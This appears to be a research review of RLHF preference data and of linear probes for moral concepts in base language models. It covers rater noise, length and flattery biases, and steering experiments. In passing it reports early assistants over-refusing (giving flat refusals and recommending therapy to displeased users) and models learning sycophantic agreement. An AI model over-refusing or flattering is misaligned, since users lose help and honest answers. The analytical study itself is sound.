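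Bai and colleagues tested the same idea on language models by updating their reward model and assistant roughly every week. To separate the effect of fresh data from that of more data, they compared two assistants, each trained with about 44,000 comparisons. The first assistant's comparisons all involved answers from the initial model, while two thirds of the second's involved answers from improved models instead. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant.

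Their project also shows how developers can trace a fault to its source. Early assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed their own design, because workers who tried to provoke bad behaviour had picked the *more* harmful answer at each turn. These choices showed the assistant what to avoid but not how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request, so a flat refusal scored well. The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to have workers choose the best reply instead.

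New comparisons can correct a reward model that mispredicts the raters, but not mistakes that the raters themselves keep making. Bai and colleagues' reward model made its worst error on a question about American presidential elections, where it strongly preferred a polished explanation with the wrong number of electors to an honest "I don't know". New comparisons would help only if raters checked the number. Comparisons also become less informative as answers improve and differences get subtler. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the initial model's answers, but 67% of choices between the newest answers.

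Still, this is the best argument for comparisons. A researcher who finds a probe misfiring also needs human judgements to confirm the error, and probably new examples to fix it. Even a developer who relied on elicitation would have reason to keep asking people about the model's actual behaviour.

### Removing artifacts from the data

Critics object that learning from comparisons rewards length, confidence and flattery. Defenders reply that these artifacts can be measured and therefore removed. They suggest better raters, several raters for each pair, written guidelines, and counterfactual training pairs, which differ only in the feature that should not affect the judgment.

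Having several raters label each comparison is a good way to reduce random mistakes. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, and their raters agreed about 73% of the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that every pair has a right answer and that each rater independently finds it with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.73 when p is about 0.84. The majority vote of three such raters would be right 93% of the time, and that of five would be right 97% of the time.

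But when most raters make the same mistake, adding raters makes the wrong answer win more often. In the earlier invented example, raters chose the better answer only 40% of the time when the worse one flattered the user. A majority of three such raters would choose the better answer 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%. Better raters might resist flattery, but agreement is a poor way to find them. The extra group that Ouyang and colleagues hired without a screening test agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened team.

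Guidelines can target a shared mistake, but they can also create one. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Guidelines also weaken the case for comparisons, since a model that can read them may need fewer examples of people applying them.

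A counterfactual pair might set the teriyaki answer from the beef-patty example beside a copy padded to three times its length, and train the reward model to score the two equally. That works only if somebody has already decided that the extra length is worthless. All these remedies rely on someone being able to tell an artifact from a preference, and the comparisons alone cannot supply that knowledge. Suppose the scores that best fit the raters' choices are

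r = 2 × correctness + 0.3 × hundreds of words

The raters may want detail, or they may want only correctness but mistake length for effort. Both explanations predict the same choice in every pair, so more comparisons of the same kind will never show which is right.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more extreme version, due to Armstrong and Mindermann. A common model of choice makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(k × U), where U is how much the person values it and k is how reliably they choose what they value. Changing the sign of both k and U leaves the product unchanged. The same choices therefore fit both a person who wants good answers and usually picks them, and a person who wants bad answers and usually fails to pick them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that favouring the simpler explanation does not reliably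 rule out the absurd one.

Breaking the tie requires outside knowledge. This is easy to get for dead links, because anyone can click on them. For length, developers can give raters more time and see whether the preference persists. This fits a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to interpret errors as sensible shortcuts by people with limited time and attention, and to give more weight to choices made after longer thought. Giving raters more time would not expose a taste for flattery that survives reflection. To detect that, developers have to rely on their own view of a good answer, or on a concept of helpfulness from a source other than the comparisons. A pretrained model is one possible source, so defending comparisons may require eliciting that concept from the model.

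### Preferences as a target and as data

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether developers should aim at preferences. A preference ranks one option above another without showing why. Two raters may prefer the same answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is short. Their recorded preferences are identical, but they would disagree when choosing between a long honest answer and a short evasive one. To predict what people would endorse in new cases, a model needs the reasons behind their choices. Those reasons usually involve concepts such as honesty or health, which both describe and evaluate.

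A single reward score also assumes that people can rank any two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country, where they risk severe poverty, and a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say which is better, yet not consider them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher income in one would settle the choice, but the person might still be unable to decide. Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent this, and the data tend to leave such cases out. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that raters called incomparable, and Bai and colleagues dropped those where the rater expressed only the weakest preference.

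Preferences also change, partly because of the systems meant to satisfy them. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish an assistant that respects people from one that shapes what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a system with standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, for example, would help with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is better.

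The same paper gives the best answer to this challenge. Raters in RLHF judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, usually for somebody else and under a developer's instructions. They seldom report what they want for themselves. On this reading, their preferences "merely serve as data" from which a model learns a standard. The raters' own wishes need not be complete, stable or admirable, as long as their judgements follow the standard well enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade time against comfort, but doubt that it will work for everything a general-purpose assistant does.

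This answer implies that raters' choices have no authority of their own. If a choice is only evidence about a standard, it can be wrong, and developers may weigh it against other evidence, including what a model learned from text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts, though the researchers would build that knowledge into a more structured model of how people decide.

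A more radical proposal, *Position* (2026), rejects aggregated preferences as a target because even coherent and legitimate ones often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes that developers aim for competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Comparisons could still be useful under that scheme. For example, developers could ask people to compare a consoling half-truth with a franker reply to help judge whether the half-truth breaks the honesty rule.

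## What linear probes find in base models

Eliciting a concept of right and wrong from a model only works if the model learned one in pretraining. Linear probes are the most direct way to check, but a successful probe can support claims of very different strength. Given the sentence "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother", a network might register that the sentence has moral content (detection). It might represent this lie as better than one told to humiliate him (judgement). Or that judgement might influence the text the network generates next (use). Elicitation requires at least judgement, but much of the recent evidence is about detection.

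### An axis from "don't" to "do"

Schramowski and colleagues were looking for judgement when they analysed BERT. Acceptable actions lay towards one end of the line that their principal component analysis found, and unacceptable ones towards the other. To score a new phrase with sentence vector u, they took

score = u·m

where m is a vector of length 1 along the line, and divided by the size of the score for "kill people". With invented numbers, if "kill people" has a raw score of −4 and "water the plants" has 1, the final scores are −1 and 0.25.

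The direction is clearer in BERT than in the Universal Sentence Encoder. In BERT, the components after the first had little to do with whether an action was acceptable. In the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component explained 12.1% of the variance, about half as much as in BERT, and the second explained 7.9%. The researchers could not find a single clear direction there. The BERT vectors came from Sentence-BERT, a version that its developers had trained further on labelled sentence pairs, so the direction may not be due to pretraining alone.

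The human ratings came from workers on the crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk and from the 29 students, who answered 117 yes-or-no questions about what one should do. Of the questions, 23 used a bare verb such as "kill", 82 added context, as in "kill time", and 12 used "be", "become" or "have", which mean little on their own. An action's human score was the share of students who said yes, so 22 yes answers out of 29 would give 0.76. The agreement with BERT's scores is weaker evidence than it sounds. The bare verbs included five very positive and five very negative ones, so a method that could only tell "love" from "kill" would produce some correlation.

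BERT also gave low scores to having a gun in every context the researchers tried, which matched the students' views. The low scores could reflect a moral judgement about guns or be another effect of word associations, since either could explain the match.

### Pleasant and right

The same technique can find how pleasant a situation is for someone, which is related to morality but not the same thing. ETHICS, a benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, tests models on justice, deontology, virtue, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Its utilitarianism task presents two scenarios and asks which is more pleasant for the person in them. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) chose between the scenarios using only the first principal component of sentence vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 embedding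 model. This method was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large after full fine-tuning on the task's training data.

The closeness of those figures suggests that a model can learn from pretraining most of what it would learn about wellbeing from thousands of labels. But the two results come from different networks, and BERT-large dates from 2018, so the comparison partly reflects progress in pretraining. Embedding models also receive extra training to place related texts near each other. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so someone still has to decide which end is pleasant.

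The more serious difficulty is that the moral direction in BERT may reflect pleasantness rather than morality. If scenarios vary most in how pleasant they are, verbs may too, because stealing, lying and killing are unpleasant to read about. Researchers can separate morality from pleasantness by testing cases such as giving a frightened patient bad news, which is right but unpleasant, or enjoying a stolen cake, which is wrong but pleasant. A probe that gets such cases right detects more than pleasantness. Few probing datasets contain many of them, because researchers usually pick clear examples, in which the wrong act is usually also unpleasant.

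### When moral meaning becomes readable

The non-profit Ai2 publishes checkpoints of its OLMo models, which are copies saved during pretraining, so researchers can see when a probe first detects a distinction. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one for every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. Each dataset consisted of pairs of nearly identical sentences. In the table, onset is the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reached 70%. "Words only" is the accuracy of a simple classifier based only on which words a sentence contains.

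| What differs within a pair | Example | Words only | Onset (steps) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | betrayed / greeted the woman | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| One adjective of praise or blame | excellent / terrible food | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| A mild word that changes the moral meaning | lied to protect / to humiliate | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammar | finished report / finished the report, in the wrong order | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

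By step 5,000, the model had seen roughly 11 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the 2.2 trillion used to train the finished version. Step 5,000 is the average onset over four random splits of the data. The onset was at step 4,000 in two splits and step 7,000 in the other two.

The onsets in the table follow the same order as the words-only scores, so the probe succeeds sooner on datasets that are easier to classify without using meaning. The table therefore does not establish that models learn moral vocabulary first and moral understanding later. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the timing alone cannot separate moral understanding from easy vocabulary.

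A transfer test gives better evidence. The mild-word dataset has 200 hand-written pairs in four patterns, which vary the motive (as with the lie to the parents), the recipient (a man gives his last loaf to a hungry stranger or a wealthy one), the consequence (a sister is kept safe or hurt), or a person's role (an innocent or a guilty prisoner is freed). Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three patterns and tested them on the fourth, which shared almost none of the distinguishing words. On the finished model, the probes averaged 84.8% accuracy, ranging from 80% to 91% across the four patterns, compared with 59.8% for the words-only classifier. The ability appeared early in training, with transfer accuracy at 67% by step 2,000 and about 82% by step 9,000.

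This is the strongest evidence here that a base model represents judgement, because both sentences in a pair have moral content and the probe has to tell the better from the worse. The words-only classifier is a weak baseline, though, because it cannot link "humiliate" to "hurt", as almost any network trained on text could. A probe that picked up only the nastiness of individual words could therefore transfer from one word to the other. The loaf of bread example counts against this explanation, since "hungry" is the less pleasant word but marks the better act. If most pairs in that pattern are similar, a probe for nastiness should have done badly on them, but accuracy was at least 80% on every pattern.

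The labels are also debatable. In the prisoner example, a judge accepts a gift to free someone. Freeing the innocent prisoner is presumably the better act, but the judge takes a bribe in both versions. Giving bread to a wealthy stranger seems more pointless than wrong. The probe recovers which version of each pair its writer preferred, and that preference will usually but not always match a considered moral view.

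Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise in the activations it took to push a probe's accuracy below 60%. The test used copies of the checkpoint from step 1,000, each given a little extra training on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on Darwin. Probes on all three copies were 74% to 75% accurate, so the moral texts gave no advantage over Darwin. Noise disrupted the copy trained on bare statements most easily, although after a correction for the scale of the activations, the interval for its difference from the fable copy barely excluded zero. Probes can thus be equally accurate on two networks even when one encodes the distinction less robustly.

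### Real posts, before and after post-training

Probes perform much worse on ordinary writing. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each. They used moral foundations theory, a psychological taxonomy that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. For each of the first five, they gathered about 200 one-sentence vignettes, such as a man snickering at a cancer patient. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for breaches of social convention from the average for each foundation's vignettes, which gave one direction per foundation and layer.

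They then scored Reddit posts that human readers had labelled by foundation. In the best base model, Qwen2.5-7B, a post about a given foundation outscored a comparison post 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the base models, the median was highest for authority, at 61%, and lowest for loyalty, at 56%. All 35 combinations of base model and foundation were above 55%.

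Even these modest figures somewhat overstate how well the direction separates the posts, because they come from whichever layer did best. In the Llama base model with 8 billion parameters, moral posts scored below the comparison posts in 33% of the layer-by-layer checks. With a meaningless direction, this would happen about half the time. Finding one layer that works out of about 30 is a fairly weak test.

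Comparing each base model with its post-trained version, Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training reorganizes existing moral structure rather than creating it. The changes differed between model families. Post-training widened the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations of the scores in the smaller Llama and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral, but narrowed it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. These results don't suggest that models first acquire moral distinctions from raters, whose influence seems, if anything, to have weakened those distinctions in Qwen2.5-7B.

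"Rewires" may be too weak a word for the smaller Llama, because its wrong-way readings fell from 33% to 4% after post-training. The base models also probably didn't learn only from human writing, since web text now includes a good deal written by post-trained chatbots.

Yu and colleagues checked whether their directions might only track negative feeling. They ran the vignettes through VADER, a program that rates sentiment from −1 to 1 mainly by looking up words. Breaches of convention averaged +0.01, authority −0.19 and loyalty +0.21, with the other foundations in between. There was no general shift towards negative language, so a count of unhappy words cannot explain all five directions. But VADER will mostly miss distress that comes from the situation, such as someone snickering at a cancer patient. The directions could therefore still track how distressing the situations are, which is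 a more plausible form of the sentiment explanation.

### How moral directions relate to one another

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures the cosine of the angle between each pair of directions that probes find for care, fairness and the other moral concepts. If the model had only a general sense that a text is morally charged, the probes would all find the same direction and every cosine would be 1. The cosines would be 0 if the concepts had nothing to do with each other, because the directions would then be at right angles.

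Each probe learned to separate sentences about one of six moral foundations from matched neutral sentences. In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between the probe directions for different foundations was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. For six non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), the average was 0.013, almost a right angle. The moral directions are therefore distinct but share a component. The values were similar in a larger OLMo model and in a model with a different architecture.

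The choice of neutral sentences strongly affects this number. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences, instead of a matched set for each, their average cosine rose to 0.53, double the 0.26 for the moral concepts. The moral probes used matched sets, so this artifact does not explain the 0.26, but it shows that experimental design alone can produce a shared direction.

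It is harder to tell what the moral directions share. Care, fairness and loyalty are related concepts, while tense and topic are not, so some gap between the moral average of 0.26 and the non-moral average of 0.013 was to be expected however the model represents morality. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional. A fairer comparison would use a family of emotional but non-moral concepts, such as grief after a natural death, stage fright and delight at a view, each with its own neutral counterparts. If these directions also averaged around 0.26, the common part would probably be emotional charge. If they stayed near zero, the case that the common part is moral would be much stronger. Reblitz-Richardson names a control of this kind as the main one missing. Sentiment was one of the six non-moral concepts, but a single emotional concept cannot show what emotional concepts have in common.

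Moral foundations theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The six directions showed no sign of this grouping. But there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the lowest p-value the test could produce was 0.10, too high to confirm the prediction at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Yu and colleagues found no such grouping either, in a different set of models. Loyalty and authority lay close together in both studies. Sanctity most often grouped with care in the OLMo models, but stood apart from everything else in 12 of Yu and colleagues' 14 models. They take their results as support for the view that morality has several separate dimensions, but the near-overlap of loyalty and authority in all 14 models fits that view poorly.

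Labels were essential for finding these directions. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the activations of moral sentences without labels, the clusters barely matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A concept can therefore be easy to read with labels even if the model's activations don't naturally group by it. Unsupervised methods do not always fail, however. Contrast-consistent search, for instance, looks for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

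The same experiments bear on Wentworth's doubt about whether models represent how people trade off the things they care about. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, each setting two foundations against each other, as when a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. About 12% of each dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Both foundations contributed about equally. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as the model representing the conflict rather than a verdict on it. But the probes learned only to separate dilemmas from neutral text. Nobody labelled which side should win, so the probes could not have found a verdict even if the model had one. The results are evidence that the model detects both concerns, but they don't show whether it represents how people trade them off.

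### Why high accuracy proves little

All six foundation probes in OLMo-2 1B reached 100% accuracy at some layer, as did all six non-moral probes, including the ones for tense and number. The foundation probes used the same pairs as the "betrayed / greeted" row in the table above. The words-only classifier scored 86% on those pairs, so most of the foundation probes' accuracy can be achieved without any network.

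Three usual safeguards address this directly. The first is to keep every pair containing certain loaded words out of the training set, so the probe cannot learn those words. The second is to reword the sentences, and the third is to put loaded words in harmless sentences, as with "kill time". Reblitz-Richardson describes all three but ran none of them, arguing that transfer between the four patterns of mild-word pairs is a stricter test. That argument is reasonable for the claim about context, but it does not support the results on the geometry of the foundations, which are based on the pairs with loaded words.

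Hewitt and Liang proposed a more general check in 2019, called a control task. They gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, then tested how well a probe could learn the labels. A probe that learns them well is memorising words, so the evidence for a real concept is how much more accurate the probe is on the real labels than on the arbitrary ones. The foundation probes could easily memorise, since each has 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences. A linear classifier with so many more parameters than examples can usually fit any labelling of its training set.

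The test sets were also tiny, with 8 pairs (16 sentences) per foundation. A probe that gets all 16 sentences right could, at 95% confidence, have a true accuracy as low as 79%. Picking the best of 16 layers inflates the result further. A probe with a true accuracy of 90% would get a perfect score about 19% of the time at any one layer. If the layers were independent, at least one would have a perfect score 96% of the time. The layers are similar to one another, so the chance is lower, but "100% at its best layer" is still easy to reach. Reblitz-Richardson accordingly treats these accuracies only as a sign that the content is easy to decode.

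The pairs raise another problem for claims about base models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model that has been through post-training, wrote the candidates from examples by a human author, and a language model also judged whether the neutral sentences were neutral. If Claude has a characteristic way of writing about betrayal, the probe may detect that style. And if post-training has shaped what Claude counts as moral, the probe shows only that a base model can reproduce Claude's distinction, not that it would make the same distinction on its own. Yu and colleagues also had a language model write most of their vignettes, though human experts reviewed every one and people wrote the test posts.

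Reblitz-Richardson addressed this by deriving new directions from 30 published vignettes that psychologists had written and tested on human respondents. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the new directions again had positive cosines with each other. Their cosines with the original directions for the same foundations ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the two sets agree somewhat. But two directions that both represent authority should have a cosine far above 0.07, and the general moral component could account for some of the overlap. With only five vignettes per foundation, the new directions were bound to be noisy.

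Directions also depend on how they are computed. On the original pairs, subtracting average activations gave directions with a cosine of about 0.7 to those from trained probes, while a method based on principal components gave mostly unrelated ones. A model may have a range of fairness directions that sort a given set of sentences about equally well, rather than a single one.

When Reblitz-Richardson applied the foundation probes to the dilemma stories, the probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance at classifying single texts as moral or neutral, because their cut-off points did not suit the new style of writing. But given a story and its neutral counterpart, the probes for all six foundations scored the story higher more than 95% of the time. This is encouraging for elicitation, because a method that only has to rank two answers to the same prompt, as a reward model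 does, would not need the cut-off.

### From reading a judgement to using it

To test whether models use these directions, Yu and colleagues intervened. While a model answered a questionnaire about moral values, they changed its activation at one layer to

h′ = h + α·v

where v is the direction for a foundation and α sets the strength, up to 20% of the activation's usual length. They computed each answer as an average over the five-point scale, so a model that gives 60% probability to "4" and 40% to "5" scores 4.4. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, they found a layer where the score for the foundation rose and fell in proportion to α. General knowledge, measured on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

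The 68 out of 70 result is weaker evidence than it seems. Almost any smooth function responds in proportion to a small enough change in any direction, and about half of all random directions would raise a given score. Since the researchers searched every layer for a response of the right sign, a direction with no moral meaning might often have passed too. The size of the effect is more informative, ideally compared with that of random directions of the same length.

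In some base models the effect was small. Based on the slopes Yu and colleagues report, the strongest push moved the score by about 0.08 points in the smaller Llama base model and 0.03 in the Mistral one. In the post-trained versions, the same relative push moved it by about 0.28 and 0.52. But the Qwen base models responded two to four times as strongly as their post-trained versions. Post-training can therefore either strengthen or weaken a moral direction's effect on a model's answers.

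Pushing models towards loyalty, authority and sanctity, rather than care and fairness, also shifted their answers on a separate survey of values and a question about political views, in the way that research on people would predict. This makes it less likely that the directions merely encode the wording of the vignettes. Adding a "care" direction may still make the model treat care as the topic of conversation, which could lead it to rate care as more important. A change in questionnaire answers also doesn't show that the model would judge a particular case differently, such as whether a lie was justified, or act on that judgement.

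Removing a direction tests more closely whether the model uses it. Reblitz-Richardson tried this on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and found that removing a foundation's direction disturbed the model's continuations of text about that foundation in particular. The experiment lacked a comparison with random directions, and the paper presents it as preliminary.

Base models do not seem to apply moral judgements by default. The large Llama 2 base model that Lin and colleagues tested refused most malicious requests only when its prompt included an instruction, although its weights were the same either way. A probe might well have detected "harmful" in the activations equally accurately in both cases, without showing whether the model would refuse.

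## What preference data reward besides better answers

Most developers use human comparisons to select which of a base model's concepts the model should apply. How well this works depends on how often raters prefer an answer for reasons other than its quality. If they mostly choose the longer, tidier or more flattering answer, developers would do better to draw on the base model's existing concept of "helpful" and use few comparisons or none.

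### Noise, shared bias and added bias

Complaints about preference data often run together raters' random mistakes, tastes that most raters share, and tastes that the reward model acquires on its own. An invented example separates them. Suppose raters' choices between answers A and B follow

log-odds of choosing A = 1.0 × quality gap + 0.8 × length gap

Each gap is A's value minus B's, in units of a typical difference, and the logistic function σ turns log-odds into a probability. If A is better by 0.5 but shorter by 1, the log-odds are 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and A wins only about 43% of the time, compared with 62% if raters ignored length. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly will score B higher, even though B is the worse answer.

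More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because they make the estimate more precise but leave it near 0.8. A thousand comparisons would typically put the estimate within about 0.15 of that value, and a hundred thousand within about 0.015.

Random noise, by contrast, doesn't change which of two answers comes out ahead. If a third of the choices were coin flips, A's win rate would move from 43% to 45%. Coin flips pull win rates towards 50% but never past it, and enough data averages them out.

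A reward model can also put more weight on length than the raters do, say 1.2 instead of 0.8. It would then give A a 33% chance of winning. This might happen if the network detects length more easily than quality and longer answers in the training data are usually better. Giving raters more time would not remove the extra 0.4, because their judgments did not cause it.

### How much is noise

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) measured "alignment resistance", the share of preference pairs in which a reward model scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. They tested two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, the public version of Bai and colleagues' comparisons. Alignment resistance was 43% for the model trained only on other datasets and 26% for the one also trained on HH-RLHF.

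"Resistance" may be too strong a word, because noise in the labels could produce the same result by itself. By the same calculation as for InstructGPT's raters, the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported implies that each person finds the right answer about 75.5% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would therefore disagree with about a quarter of the labels, and a model could match them all only by memorising the raters' mistakes.

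Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 73% of pairs, both answers got the same labels. Yes-or-no labels miss small differences, but the researchers' own reading confirmed that the answers were often indistinguishable. Where the labels did differ, they favored the human's choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models had ranked as the human did, but in only 34% of the pairs that both had ranked the other way. In that second group, the raters may have made mistakes, or the three models may share a preference that people lack, and agreement among the models cannot show which explanation is right.

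### From suspected biases to a list of features

Early studies tested one suspected bias at a time. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined length, and later researchers cite it for the link between longer answers and raters' choices. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) looked at the appeal of assertive answers.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A logistic regression on all 23 features predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs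 was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also favored truthful answers. This evidence suggests that flattery is one of many modest influences on raters' choices.

Such a study can only find features its designers thought to include. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for discovering features from the data instead. An embedding model first turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting answer B's list from answer A's summarizes how the two differ, but the individual numbers have no readable meaning.

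A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to represent this difference using 32 features and to reconstruct the original from them. Training allows an average of only four non-zero features per pair, which pushes each feature towards representing one recognisable difference. A feature's value is positive when A has more of it and negative when B does.

A language model names each feature by reading five answer pairs on which the feature has large values and describing what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the second model's judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values.

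Finally, they bring in the raters' choices and fit

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Including ℓ means that β measures the feature's association with winning among answers of similar length. In the invented example, γ would pick up the taste for length.

The human choices are used only in this last step, so the researchers can distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if the two answers differ in the relevant way often enough for people's choices to show it, and expressed if that difference then predicts which answer people choose. If every answer in a dataset is polite, neither researchers nor a reward model can learn from the choices whether raters care about politeness.

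The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they recommended something cheap or luxurious. Developers can therefore check what a dataset can measure by comparing the candidate answers before they pay anyone to label them.

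### What raters favoured in seven datasets

Across the seven datasets, raters consistently favoured direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, being direct and on topic raised an answer's predicted win rate by 36 percentage points, while using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. Most other preferences varied by dataset, and the datasets also collected preferences differently. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, while the Reddit dataset uses upvotes as a measure of preference.

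| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Hedges or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
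| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Offers a joke instead of advice | +3 |

Developers who pool the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena datasets are training on contradictory judgements. HH-RLHF raters penalised answers that went along with dangerous requests, while Chatbot Arena voters penalised refusals more heavily than anything else.

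Movva and colleagues measured predictive power by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives response A better odds in a pair that A won than in a pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The sparse features averaged 0.672 and a fine-tuned reward model 0.766, so a handful of nameable features per pair achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applies the approach to six datasets, likewise attributes much of the signal that embeddings can predict to 5 to 10 concepts. A larger reward model did hardly better than the smaller one, which suggests that much of the remaining unpredictability comes from noise in the choices or disagreement between people.

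Being direct and on topic is part of a good answer, so two thirds of the predictable signal is not necessarily artifact. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so correctness could predict fewer of the choices than it would in everyday use. The effects are also correlations, which can mislead about what raters objected to.

When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind Community Alignment's 34-point penalty for sustainability, they found that the topic was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The annotators were right to mark down the digressions, but a reward model could still learn from them that sustainability is bad, and then penalise it in answers to questions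 about the environment. Similarly, an annotator may reasonably prefer a useful answer to an evasive one, and the reward model may learn to penalise all expressions of doubt.

### Agreeing with the user

Sharma and colleagues' finding does not show whether raters like flattery or like answers that agree with users who happen to be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate the two. A Gemini model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. They then took the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

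| Gap in favour of the more agreeable answer (points) | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these numbers weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. That seems fair for HH-RLHF, because the gap nearly disappears on invalid moral claims. It is less convincing for Chatbot Arena, where the gap is larger on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, and people may be especially reluctant to hear that they behaved badly.

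Community Alignment's overall gap is small partly because 69.8% of its comparisons offered two equally agreeable answers, which could not show whether raters preferred agreement. When ties are left out of all three datasets, raters still chose the more agreeable answer less often in Community Alignment (52%) than in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena (about 59% in each). The preference for agreement therefore seems to depend on whom developers ask and how.

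These gaps are not adjusted for other qualities of the answers. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, and the better model may also be the more agreeable one. A language model assigned the grades, but its grades matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items, and grades from two other graders showed overall gaps in the same direction.

Even raters who reward agreement only when the user is right can produce a reward model that favors flattery. If most user claims in a dataset are valid, raters will usually prefer the response that agrees. A reward model that cannot distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may then reward agreement with both.

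### What the reward model adds

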